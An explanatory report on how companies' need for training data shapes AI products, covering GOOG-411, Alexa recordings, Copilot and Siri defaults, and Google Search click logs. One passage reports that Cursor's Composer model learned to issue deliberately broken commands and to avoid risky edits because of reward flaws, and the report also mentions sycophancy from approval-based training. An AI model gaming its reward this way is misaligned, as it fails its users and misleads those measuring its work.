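# When the need for training data, not user benefit, shapes AI products

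## What it means for data to set a product's incentives

A voice assistant such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa turns speech into text and the text into an action, such as setting a timer. The company that makes it decides whether the phone or speaker processes the speech itself or sends the recording to the company's servers. Servers can run larger programs than a speaker can, which is an engineering reason to use them. Using them can also give the company a record of what people ask for and how they phrase it, and companies train speech systems on such records. Apple uses both methods, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Amazon withdrew Alexa's on-device setting in March 2025, ahead of an AI upgrade, according to Android Authority's *Your Amazon Echo is losing the ability to process Alexa commands on-device* (2025).

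AI systems learn from examples, and examples of people using a product are hard to get without offering one. A company that trains AI therefore has a reason to build, price and configure its products so that their use yields such examples. The *data motive* is the part of a company's reason for a product choice that comes from the training data the choice yields. It may or may not favor the same choices as *user benefit*, which is what a product is worth to its users on reflection. User benefit differs from *engagement*, which is how much and how often people use a product, and from approval in the moment. People spend evenings on things they later wish they had skipped, and they can like an answer that misleads them.

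### How use becomes training data

Almost every online service logs what a person entered, what came back and what the person did next, but a company has to process that log before it can train on it. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), researchers wanted a model to predict whether a user of a Chinese-language platform would like, share, save or dislike the next item. They began with 636 million logged events from 2.5 million users, and after filtering and balancing they had 435,000 training samples, each with a history of 150 steps. Some of that reduction was deliberate sampling, not waste, but the number of events a product generates is still a poor guide to how much its owner can learn from them.

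*Usable data* means records of use that a company may lawfully train on and that are clear enough to learn from. Permission can depend on small details of design. Apple stores the Siri audio that reaches its servers only if the user has opted in to a programme for improving Siri. But it does store transcripts, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and may use them for training for up to two years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets people opt out of training. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company may use the entire conversation for training.

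Clarity depends largely on *user signals*, the traces of how people respond to a product, such as clicks, ratings, choices between two answers, and return visits. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. The records GitHub may use for training include the suggestions a programmer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, how the programmer moved through a project, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. An accepted suggestion is much easier to learn from than one nobody reacted to, because the acceptance serves as a label.

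Some training data serves as examples for a model to imitate. Much of it now goes into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries outputs and the training process adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score is the *reward signal*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

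Corrections carry more information than ratings because a thumbs-down only marks an answer as bad, while a reply such as "shorter, and leave out the history" also describes a better one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models directly on users' conversations, using these replies and each person's earlier chats, and reported gains on reasoning and other tasks. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. It drew on the directions customers gave in conversation and treated sessions that ended in a purchase as examples of success. A purchase is a clear outcome, but it only shows that a sale was made, so such a dataset records no success when the assistant sensibly talks a shopper out of buying anything.

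The richest record is the *agent session*, which captures an AI system carrying out a task in steps, including the user's instructions and corrections. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor uses sessions with Composer, its coding model. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from people working with it, and converts their reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the model, checks the result against a set of tests and releases it again. A full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's engineers wanted the sessions because they could simulate a programmer's computer well, but could simulate the programmer much less well.

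### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a company picks, from the designs open to it, the one that maximises

*R* + *v* × *D* − *C*

where *R* is revenue, *C* is cost, *D* is the number of usable records the design yields and *v* is what one more record is worth to the company as training material. The user cares only about user benefit. User benefit appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the company's choice only so far as unhappy users pay less or leave, which lowers *R*.

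The voice assistant can then serve as a worked example. All the figures below are invented, and they are per user per month.

| | On-device | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.00 | $2.80 |
| Cost | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Usable records | 0 | 100 |
| Company's return, if records are worthless | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Company's return, if a record is worth $0.005 | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| User benefit, after what the user pays | $2.00 | $1.70 |

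Before counting the value of the data, the cloud design is worth 40 cents less to the company than the alternative. It yields 100 records, so the company switches to it once a record is worth more than $0.40 ÷ 100, or $0.004, even if the product's value to its users stays the same.

The last row shows that moving to the cloud costs the user 30 cents. At $0.005 a record, the company gains 10 cents, so the two together are 20 cents worse off. The company's gain exceeds the user's loss only when a record is worth more than $0.007. Between $0.004 and $0.007, the company still makes the switch, but no side payment could leave both parties better off. At $0.01, the company gains 60 cents and could compensate the user with 30 cents and keep the other 30, though the formula does not require this payment.

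*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) derives the central mechanism in a more general setting. In the model, every sale produces records as a by-product, and the records help a firm forecast the best way to make its product. Every firm should therefore charge a little less than it otherwise would, because each sale brings in data as well as money. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a firm may rationally keep producing at a price of zero if the records are valuable enough, and that an entrant with no data, whose product is at first too poor to sell at a profit, must lose money before it can make any. Firms in the model use data for forecasting rather than for training a chatbot, but the argument depends only on use creating records that have later value.

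Their analysis also suggests that *v* will change over time. When a firm has little data, more of it improves the product, which brings more customers and so more data. Later, each additional record helps less, and old records lose value as the world they describe changes. The data motive should therefore be strongest for a new product, or for a kind of record that the company does not yet have.

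If the data from people's use of a product covers part of its price, users should get a discount. Brookings' *The partial data barter trades of the digital economy* defines that discount as the gap between the actual price and the price the firm would have charged with no data in the exchange. Center for Data Innovation's *No, the Data Economy Is Not a Barter Economy* (2021) rejects the comparison with barter because a person who trades away apples no longer has them, while a person who reveals a taste for bananas can reveal it again to any number of websites. That is true of the data, and it is a fair warning against calling data collection theft, but the incentive depends on what the company gains, not on whether users still have their data. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that many firms can use the same data at once, and the zero price still follows. Users may also lose something other than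 the data, such as privacy or an on-device setting.

### When the motives agree and when they part

Records often benefit the person who supplied them, though the example assumed they don't. If training on everyone's pooled records makes the assistant worth over 30 cents a month more to each user, the cloud design benefits users too, and the data motive has pushed the company towards a design its customers would choose. OpenAI makes this case for ChatGPT, saying that shared conversations improve the models' general abilities and help them solve the user's own problems.

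Cursor's figures are better evidence because they compare versions of one product in actual use. Cursor trained Tab, which suggests the next piece of code, on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. It found that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so Tab interrupted people less and its suggestions helped more often. With Composer, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the measures closely resemble the signals Cursor trains on, but kept edits are a better sign of user benefit than clicks are.

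The need for training data conflicts most obviously with privacy, since a company can't use a record that never leaves the phone for training on its servers. It also gives the company a reason to interrupt users. A request to rate an answer or choose between two drafts takes a few seconds of the user's time, and most of its value may lie in improving the next version of the model. The need for data can also affect when a product is released. An entrant in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model sells low-quality goods partly to learn from the sales, and a company that needs records of real use has the same reason to release a product before it is good.

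Some of the gains go to other products. Apple may use Siri transcripts to improve Search and Translate, which a given Siri user may never open. In September 2026 it added another use for Siri data. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reported that people setting up the new Siri now see a request to share audio and text to improve Apple's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Apple had earlier stated that it did not train these models on user interactions. Press reports collected by Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, describe a reversal but note that only the use is new, while the kinds of data have stayed the same. In the formula, a new use for old records raises *v*, which can change later design decisions even when data collection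 has not changed.

Competition may not close the gap. De Cornière and Taylor (2025), in *Data and competition*, find that data has two opposite effects. It makes each customer worth more, so firms compete harder to win customers, with lower prices or better service. But it also helps a firm capture more of the customer's gain from the deal. Which effect dominates depends on how the firm uses the data. Competition alone may also fail to solve a second problem, which is that one person's records reveal something about other people. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows that the difference between data's value to society and the price a firm pays for it grows with the number of consumers. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the market is efficient without such spillovers, but firms trade too much data when the spillovers are harmful. The model also holds fixed the number of records a firm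 gets from each unit of output, which is what differs between the on-device assistant and the cloud one.

### Telling the data motive from other motives

A company can want records, or users, for reasons unrelated to training. With an advertising motive, it wants to show people more adverts or aim them better. With a growth motive, it accepts losses now for a large user base later. With a subscription motive, it gives something away in the hope that people will pay for more. A *free tier*, the unpaid version of a service, which usually has weaker data protection than business versions, could serve all of these motives and the data motive too. In the formula, the other motives belong to *R*, now or in the future, and only the data motive belongs to *v*.

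That suggests testing a choice by asking whether the company would still make it if it lost the right to train on the data. In this test, the company keeps its advertising, growth and subscribers, but *v* drops to zero. In the worked example, the cloud design would then return $1.60, less than the alternative's $2.00, so the data motive explains the choice. If cloud revenue had been $3.40, the cloud design would have won by 20 cents without any training, and the records' training value would only have added to its lead.

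Motives can also combine. Suppose adverts add 30 cents to the cloud design and training data adds 20, bringing its total to $2.10. That beats the on-device design, but removing either amount would make the cloud design fall short, so both motives are necessary. If each adds 50 cents instead, either alone is enough. The company would then still choose the cloud design if it lost the right to train on the data, even though the data alone would also have justified that choice. Passing the test therefore shows that the company did not need the data, but the data may still have played a part.

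Companies sometimes come close to running this test, though nobody can run it directly. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on the interactions of individual Copilot subscribers and free users unless they opted out. This is *training by default*, which means using customers' data for training unless they find and change a setting. GitHub exempted its business plans. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), from Claude's maker Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. Its new training terms cover free and paid consumer plans but not commercial services. Both companies still sell to customers whose records they have agreed not to train on, so the product survives without those records as training data. The comparison is imperfect because business customers also bring in different revenue.

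The test has to remove all training, not just the latest kind. Apple asked users for Siri recordings before it used them for foundation models, but it used the earlier recordings to improve Siri and Dictation, so the request had a training motive from the start. Apple also rules out using Siri transcripts to build marketing profiles, which removes the most common rival explanation for the request.

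### Three claims and four questions

A claim that the need for training data shapes AI products may be about why a product exists, how it is designed, or how the model trained on its data behaves. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

The claim about existence is that a company launched a product, or keeps it free, because of the data. Support for it has to come from evidence of the company's reasons, such as what its managers said or wrote at the time, or whether the product made sense without the data. The claim about design is that the data motive changed a feature, a default, a price or a safety margin in a product that might have existed anyway. Comparing the product before and after the change can help test this, as can looking at the terms offered to customers whose data the company can't use. The claim about behaviour is that training on the data makes the deployed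 model serve its users worse. For example, training a model to win approval could increase *sycophancy*, its tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Testing this claim requires experiments on models, and the company's motives have little bearing on it.

Copilot shows that the need for training data can explain a product's default setting without explaining why the product exists. GitHub built its first models from public code and hand-crafted samples, so individual users' records cannot explain why Copilot exists. The 2026 default, however, has no purpose except training. GitHub also found that programmers accepted more suggestions after it trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, which suggests that the training improved the model.

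Composer shows that the opposite result can arise without ill intent. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command. Because a discarded session carried no penalty, training favoured deliberately broken commands on tasks the model was likely to fail. Another flaw in the reward made it safer to ask the user a clarifying question than to attempt a risky edit, so the model made edits less often. Cursor noticed and corrected both faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to catch than a simulation does. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, which Composer's reward failed to do in these two cases.

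Any particular case then raises four questions:

1. What data did the company seek?
2. What did it change in order to get the data?
3. Who gained: the users who supplied the records, later users, other products, or only the company?
4. Would the company have acted the same without the data?

The answers to the first two questions are often in privacy notices, product announcements and court records. The question of who gained requires some measure of user benefit, but companies mostly publish measures of engagement or acceptance instead. The last question is the test itself. Except in the rare case where a company has put its reasons on record, answering it means judging which of several motives shaped the product when each seems sufficient to explain it.

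## Voice services that collected speech: GOOG-411 and Alexa

Google ran GOOG-411, a free telephone directory, from 2007 to 2010. In October 2007 Marissa Mayer, the vice president in charge of Google's search products, told an interviewer that she doubted free directory assistance would be profitable. "The reason we really did it," she said, was to build a speech-to-text model that Google could use for many things, including video search. Google's speech experts had told her that a robust model would need speech from a lot of people. *Google Is All About Large Amounts of Data* (2007), a post on the unofficial blog Google Operating System, interpreted her remarks as an admission that data was the main reason for the service.

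### How a phone directory trained a speech recogniser

A caller dialled 1-800-GOOG-411, said a city and state, and named a business or a type of business, such as "hardware stores". Speech recognition software turned the speech into a query, Google Maps ran the search, and a synthetic voice read out one to eight results. Google then connected the call or sent the details by text message, at no charge. Blumenthal (2010), in *Goog-411 R.I.P*, recalls using the service from October 2006, when Google was testing it under another name, and seeing billboards for it in rural towns.

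According to *Deploying GOOG-411*, a research paper by Google engineers Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues, Google saved and transcribed the calls, retrained the main parts of the recogniser on them, and put the new versions into the live service. It tested each version on the most recent calls and moved all the older ones into the training set, so that the test kept up with what people were asking for. Callers also labelled some of the data without meaning to, because going ahead and placing the call confirmed that Google had understood the request, as Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) points out.

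Google also chose not to have human operators take over difficult requests. Bacchiani and colleagues explain that callers speak to a system differently when an operator is there as backup, and say they expected the recogniser to improve with data. In the meantime, callers whose requests it couldn't handle got no number. Greenberg-Berger (2007), in *Google Offers Free Directory Assistance, Adds To Your Permanent File*, quotes the cheerful apology they heard instead, for "a small error in the system". Operators also cost money, so the need for clean data is only one explanation for leaving them out.

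### What the recordings taught the system

Speech recognisers of that period had two main parts that learned from data: an acoustic model, which linked sounds to units of speech, and a language model, which estimated which words a caller was likely to say. Bacchiani and colleagues measured both by the *correct accept rate*, the share of requests that the system accepted and interpreted correctly. They compared versions at settings where each wrongly accepted 10% of requests, because a system that accepts everything would otherwise look better than it is.

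They trained the language model on the full set of transcribed calls, then on half of it, a quarter, and so on down to a sixty-fourth. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data. The whole range of six doublings was worth about 18 percentage points, or 3 points per doubling:

accuracy with *N* records ≈ accuracy with *N*₀ records + 3 × log₂(*N* / *N*₀)

If a model starts with 1,000 records, it needs another 1,000 to gain 3 points, 2,000 more to gain the next 3, and 4,000 more to gain the 3 after that. Each time the collection doubles, one more record is worth half as much. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model predicts this decline in the value of data for a firm that already has plenty.

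Typed queries from Google Maps trained the language model better than calls did, by 6 points, though Google had vastly more of them. Official lists of business names did 33 points worse than typed queries, because people ask for "starbucks" and not "starbucks coffee". Combining all three sources gained 5 points over typed queries alone. The engineers estimated that four times as much speech would close the 6-point gap, which agrees with the formula, since four times the data is two doublings.

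But typed queries don't contain the sound that Mayer said Google needed. The published gains from adding speech were smaller. Sixty-four times more speech improved the acoustic model by only 8 points, even though the full set contained thousands of hours. Bacchiani and colleagues suggest that the test was too easy, because the same people, on the same phones, sometimes appeared in both the training and the test calls. Their experiment also measured only how well GOOG-411 speech helped GOOG-411, while Mayer wanted the speech for other products.

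The evidence from those products is less exact but more favourable. Mike Cohen, who built Google's speech group, told MIT Technology Review that GOOG-411 recordings were the main source of acoustic training data when Google added voice search to its iPhone app in November 2008. He later told Xconomy that the first voice search models "performed very well".

Two larger figures from the GOOG-411 paper need more caution. The correct accept rate rose by roughly 25 points in seven months, and the *transfer rate*, the share of calls that connected people to a business or texted them its details, rose by 35 points over about a year. Bacchiani and colleagues say that many causes contributed, including interface changes, repairs and holidays. In one experiment, more callers connected when they were offered fewer results. The transfer rate also peaked during a quiet spell before the official launch,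 when most callers were regular users whom the system already served well.

Even so, the transfer rate reflects user benefit better than most measures of engagement do. A caller who connects to a business has usually got what they called for, and the rate fell when a bug gave some callers wrong results. The recogniser and the service probably improved a great deal, but nobody can say how many of the 35 points came from training on calls.

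### What callers gained, and what Google told them

An executive in the directory business told Knowledge at Wharton that a paid directory call cost $1.80. GOOG-411 was free, worked on any phone and, according to Ozer's *What's the 411 on Google's New Service?*, carried no adverts. Callers gave Google a few seconds of recorded speech, and most also gave it their phone number. It seems a good bargain for them, and Techdirt's *Google Embracing Unintentional Crowdsourcing* defended it as an exchange of value for value, "even if not everyone is fully aware" of what the exchange was about.

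Google became clearer over time about collecting speech in exchange for the service. The passage Greenberg-Berger quoted from the privacy policy at launch covered the caller's number and the time of the call, but not the voice. Google's May 2007 announcement, *1-800-GOOG-411 freedom with speech*, presented the service as a way to reach people without an internet connection and did not mention speech training. In a post for the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, Ozer asked whether Google was building a bank of voices for new products and could answer only "Possibly".

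By February 2008, GOOG-411 callers could read in Google's *Privacy Policy Notice* (2008) that the company stored their voice commands to "improve the voice recognition capabilities of the service". Google also promised to stop recording once a call was connected and not to link the commands to caller ID. By April 2009, the service opened with the words "Calls recorded, for more info press star", according to Farber and Weinstein's *Answers From Hoogle* (2009).

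Computerwoche reported in 2010 that Google had been candid about its motives all along. Mayer did explain them to the press within six months of the launch, but callers who read only Google's notices would have learned less. The 2008 notice described improvements to "the service", and nine months later Google was using the recordings in a different service.

### Would Google have run the directory without the recordings?

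In the formula from the first section, GOOG-411 had little or no revenue, and its costs included a toll-free line, connected calls and billboards. Google therefore needed another return, either from the recordings or from future business.

Mayer's account points to the recordings as the motive, but Cohen told Xconomy that the main reason was to make Google's local search available by phone, and that the calls were also a source of valuable training data. destinationCRM's *Google Exec Outlines Speech Technology's Mobile Impact* reports a 2007 talk in which Cohen presented the directory as an answer to the needs of people on the move, so his explanation was not just hindsight. Other companies were running free directories at the time, so a company could want one for ordinary commercial reasons.

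GOOG-411's closure offers some further evidence. Google's *Goodbye to an old friend* (October 2010) announced that the service would end on 12 November and described it as a foundation for voice search and voice commands on smartphones. The company said it was "putting all of our resources into speech-enabling the next generation" of its products, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google kills its free GOOG-411 service*. Those products went on to supply far more speech. Chelba, Xu and colleagues, in *Distributed Acoustic Modeling with Back-off N-grams*, trained on 110 million spoken queries from Voice Search, about 87,000 hours. They also found that the recogniser's own high-confidence transcripts worked at least as well as hand transcripts of the same amount of speech, which made the data cheaper to use.

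GroupLens' *GOOG-411 hanging up* (2010) noted that people without a smartphone lost the most from the closure. Google had said in 2007 that it wanted to reach much the same people. It suggested that they send a text message or make free calls through Gmail, but Gmail needs an internet connection. Blumenthal had a smartphone but still missed the old service while driving, because it needed no screen.

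This makes it hard to believe that access for people who were offline was the main reason for GOOG-411. It doesn't refute Cohen, since Google may have closed the directory because it had a better way to offer local search by phone. The two accounts also overlap, since a speech model was worth having largely because Google expected people to search by voice. But Google probably wouldn't have offered a directory with no adverts and no plan to charge if it hadn't wanted the data. Mayer was a senior executive speaking while the service was new, and she had no obvious reason to play down its commercial prospects. The case supports the claim that data can explain why a product exists, and it also shows that such a product can serve its users well while the company needs them.

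### Alexa's recordings and the 2023 case

Amazon has reason to offer Alexa even without the speech data it collects. The company has sold well over 100 million Echo speakers and earned billions of dollars from them and related services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). The complaint concerned what Amazon did with the recordings. When an Echo detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", Amazon saves an audio file and a transcript of the request. By default, it kept both indefinitely and used them to train Alexa for everyone as well as to answer the person speaking.

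More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. American children's privacy law allows a company to keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. Amazon said it kept children's recordings forever to respond to commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The Justice Department replied that responding to a command takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires permanent storage.

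Amazon's handling of deletion requests reveals more about its motive. Until mid-2019, the government alleged, Amazon deleted the audio when users asked but kept the transcripts, which it could still use to improve its products. The text and the play button both disappeared from the user's screen, so both files seemed to have been deleted. Of Amazon's three reasons, only improving Alexa still applied, because Alexa had already answered the spoken request and parents could no longer read the text.

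That still doesn't prove that Amazon designed its deletion system to save training data. Large companies often leave copies of data undeleted. Amazon found in February 2018 that it was failing to delete some users' location data, thought it had fixed the fault, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, some 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings, though about half had no business need for it. These facts suggest carelessness at least as much as a plan, but a company that profits from old records has less reason to look for those it failed to delete.

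Amazon denied breaking the law when it settled. It said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, to show parents how their children used Alexa and to "provide and improve" its services. It also said customers could have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, or not saved at all. According to the complaint, Amazon introduced automatic deletion in September 2019, two months after the first formal demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that referred the case to the Justice Department.

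According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court's order required Amazon to pay a $25 million penalty, delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent wants to keep them, and delete voice and location data on request. Amazon must also tell customers how it keeps and deletes their data. The penalty was about $31 per child's profile, and the total equaled roughly 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue at the time.

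Another term, according to the FTC, bars Amazon from creating or improving "any data product" with data that customers have asked it to delete. This bears more directly on the data motive, because Amazon gains nothing from those records even if a copy survives. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, said in a statement quoted in EPIC's *FTC announces $25 million fine against Amazon for kids privacy violations* that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law."

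Training on children's speech can benefit children, because their speech patterns differ from those of adults and a system trained only on adults will misunderstand them more often. The government objected to Amazon keeping the recordings forever and keeping transcripts that parents believed they had deleted.

### The setting Amazon withdrew in 2025

Some Echo owners could turn on a setting named "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process spoken commands itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon. *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* lists exceptions, such as calls and messages. Amazon ended the setting on 28 March 2025. It told customers by email that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* (2025).

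The setting had worked on only three models, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Amazon told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it, which would be under 30,000 out of 100 million. Such low use is weak evidence of low demand, because few people could choose the setting and some who could had never heard of it. *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, for example, was written by someone who had never heard of the setting despite owning an Echo Dot that supported it.

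Amazon's technical reason is serious, because the large models behind a generative assistant need servers whether or not Amazon ever trains on another recording. The reason is less complete for an owner who only wants to set timers, since the old software could already handle such requests on the device. But to keep that software, Amazon would have to maintain a second version of Alexa for a tiny group of people, and that cost alone could justify the decision.

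Amazon also gave up most of the data it might have gained. It automatically switched the affected owners to "Don't save recordings" instead of the default setting, under which it keeps recordings. Unlike the users in the first section's worked example, owners who accepted the new setting would supply few or no usable records. Amazon would very likely have made the same change even if it had lost the right to train on recordings, so the test gives little support to the idea that training data was the reason.

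*Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the change also disabled voice ID, the feature that lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, for owners who had kept their audio at home. This may leave a smaller incentive to let Amazon save recordings, since households that do so can get the feature back. In a lawsuit over voice ID, a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents who accuse Amazon of creating voiceprints in breach of the state's biometric privacy law, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). Levine's update of 7 October 2026 reported that the parties had not settled and would go to mediation on 29 October. The case concerns identifying speakers and reveals little about whether Amazon wanted their speech for training.

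Whatever Amazon's motive, owners lost a setting that kept most of their audio from reaching the company. "Don't save recordings" instead relies on Amazon to delete the audio after it arrives. The 2023 complaint gave owners a reason to prefer the old setting, because it described years in which Amazon kept transcripts after customers pressed delete.

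## Google Search and the value of click records

Callers to GOOG-411 confirmed that Google had understood them by letting the call go through. People who search the web give similar confirmation when they click a link, and they do it far more often. "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back," Google wrote in a document that lawyers later used as evidence in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department and 11 states brought in 2020.

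In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid billions of dollars to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to be the default search engine on their products. A year later Mehta chose the remedies in his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), where he also explained in detail how click records improve a search engine.

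### From clicks to rankings

Google's software visits trillions of web pages, discards many that are spam or duplicates, and stores information about the rest in an index. When someone types a query, the engine retrieves pages from the index and ranks them using *signals*, measurements such as how well a page's text matches the query, how good the page seems in general, and how often people who made the same search clicked on it.

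The click signals come from a system called Glue, in effect an enormous log. It records each query's text and language, the user's location and device type, the results Google showed, and what the user did with them. Navboost, the part of Glue that covers ordinary web links, adds up the clicks each link received for each query, without needing to interpret the query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that Navboost was just a giant table.

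A click alone is weak evidence that a result was useful, because the searcher has seen only a title and a line or two of text. Google also records whether the person came back to the results page and how quickly, which is more informative. Someone who returns after five seconds was probably disappointed, while someone who never returns probably found what they wanted. If the person rewords the search, the new wording often shows what they meant by the old one.

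Any of these clues can mislead. A person may return to the results at once because the page answered the question in its first line. Such errors tend to even out over many searches, but an exaggerated title will attract clicks from nearly everyone. More data won't correct that unless the engine also counts quick returns. Search has an advantage here over social media feeds ranked by reactions, because a searcher usually wants something in particular and leaves evidence when they don't find it.

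Google also uses the records to decide which pages to visit, how often to revisit them and what to keep in the index. They show when the meaning of a query has changed, too. For example, people who search for "us open" may want golf in June and tennis in September.

A table of past clicks can't help with a query that nobody has made before. For such queries, Google has RankEmbed, a model that compares queries and pages by meaning, so it can find a suitable page even if the page lacks some of the query's words. Google trains RankEmbed on a sample of 70 days of search logs and on scores from paid human raters.

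### One rare query, and why it is worth more than a common one

Suppose someone in Duluth, Minnesota, searches for "oboe repair duluth" on a phone. The steps in this example follow the systems that Mehta described.

1. Google logs the words, the device and the location. It has no clicks for this query, so it ranks pages by their text and general quality. A large music shop comes first. A retired bassoonist who mends woodwind instruments comes seventh.
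2. The searcher opens the shop's page, sees that it only sells oboes, and is back on the results page within five seconds.
3. They try "woodwind repair near duluth" instead. The bassoonist's page is now third. They open it and don't come back.
4. The log now contains a quick return for the shop and a lasting visit for the bassoonist, under two wordings that seem to mean the same thing.
5. If later searchers react in the same way, the bassoonist's page rises to the top. Google can also revisit the page more often, so that new opening hours reach the index sooner.

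One searcher's behaviour proves little, so the engine has to estimate from a sample what share of people each page satisfies. If the true share is *p* and the engine has seen *n* searches, the typical error of its estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Google trained Navboost on 13 months of searches. The District Court found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine and Google's nearest rival, would take over 17 years to receive that many. Google therefore had about 16 times as many records as Bing over the same period. The table applies that ratio to the oboe search and to a very common one, with invented counts and *p* set at one half.

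| | Searches on Bing | Searches on Google | Bing's error | Google's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare query | 3 | 48 | 29 points | 7 points |
| Common query | 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.16 points | 0.04 points |

Sixteen times the data cuts the error to a quarter in both rows. This makes no practical difference for the common query, because either engine already has enough data to identify the better page, but it matters a great deal for the oboe query. If the bassoonist's page satisfies 70% of searchers and the shop's 40%, an engine with 48 searches will usually rank them correctly, while an engine with three will do little better than guessing.

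Additional data on any one query therefore quickly becomes less useful, but early data on an unfamiliar query is still valuable, because even a huge search log can contain almost nothing about it. GOOG-411's accuracy also rose more slowly as its recordings accumulated, though that service handled a much narrower range of requests.

Rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries, according to a Google document in the case. On Bing, over 38% of searches in a 12-month period were for queries that people had made fewer than 100 times. Nick Turley, who runs the product at OpenAI, estimated that rare queries account for a bit more than half of what ChatGPT's users want to do.

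The table exaggerates the gap in one respect, because it treats each query separately. A model such as RankEmbed can apply what it learned from "clarinet repair" to queries about oboes. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and it gave better results, particularly for rare queries. Better methods can evidently greatly reduce the number of records needed. But RankEmbed still learned from search logs, and Google has to retrain it on fresh ones.

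### How Google's payments brought in searches and money

By the time of the trial, Google handled 94.9% of searches on mobile phones and Bing 1.3%. Advertisers split their spending between the two companies roughly 90 to 10, almost exactly matching the companies' shares of the overall search market.

Those shares understate how much more Google could learn than Bing. An analysis of the distinct phrases people searched for over seven days found that 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, which leaves about 2% entered on both. The imbalance was greater on phones.

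Google's default contracts sent half of all searches exclusively to Google, and each search gave it a record and a chance to sell adverts. Google used the records to improve its results, which helped it keep users, and to choose more profitable adverts based on which ones people clicked. It then shared part of the income with the companies that had made it the default, and could afford to offer them more than any rival when the contracts came up for renewal. Its advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021.

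Michael Schechter of Microsoft testified that Bing performs poorly on rare, local and recent topics partly because it receives few queries about them. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that most of the queries it receives are relatively new to it. People who get poor answers leave, which gives the search engine even less data to learn from.

Google objected that nobody had calculated how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts and how much from having a good product. That was true, but the District Court held that the law did not require the calculation. Its absence still matters for this report, because the evidence shows that the contracts increased Google's lead in data but not how large the lead would have been without them.

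### What Google has to share

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let the company keep paying for default placement as long as it doesn't demand exclusivity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* summarises the reasons for allowing the payments. Without them, phone makers and browser developers would have to give Google the default position for free or accept less money from someone else. Small browser developers depend on the income, and phones might become more expensive without it.

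Instead, Mehta ordered Google to give qualifying competitors some of the data. They get certain information from the search index once, and the user records used to build Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, up to a limit the court would set later. Google keeps its models, ranking signals, human raters' scores and advertising data. Competitors can also buy search results from Google, so they can show users decent results while they build their own engines.

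Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, argued that compulsory sharing would discourage Google from innovating because it couldn't keep the full return on its work, and would discourage rivals because they could rely on Google's. Tasneem Chipty, the government's economist, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving, and that rivals would still need to offer something different to win users. Mehta accepted that Murphy had a point and narrowed the order partly for that reason. Companies would receive data only a few times, so they couldn't rely on it indefinitely.

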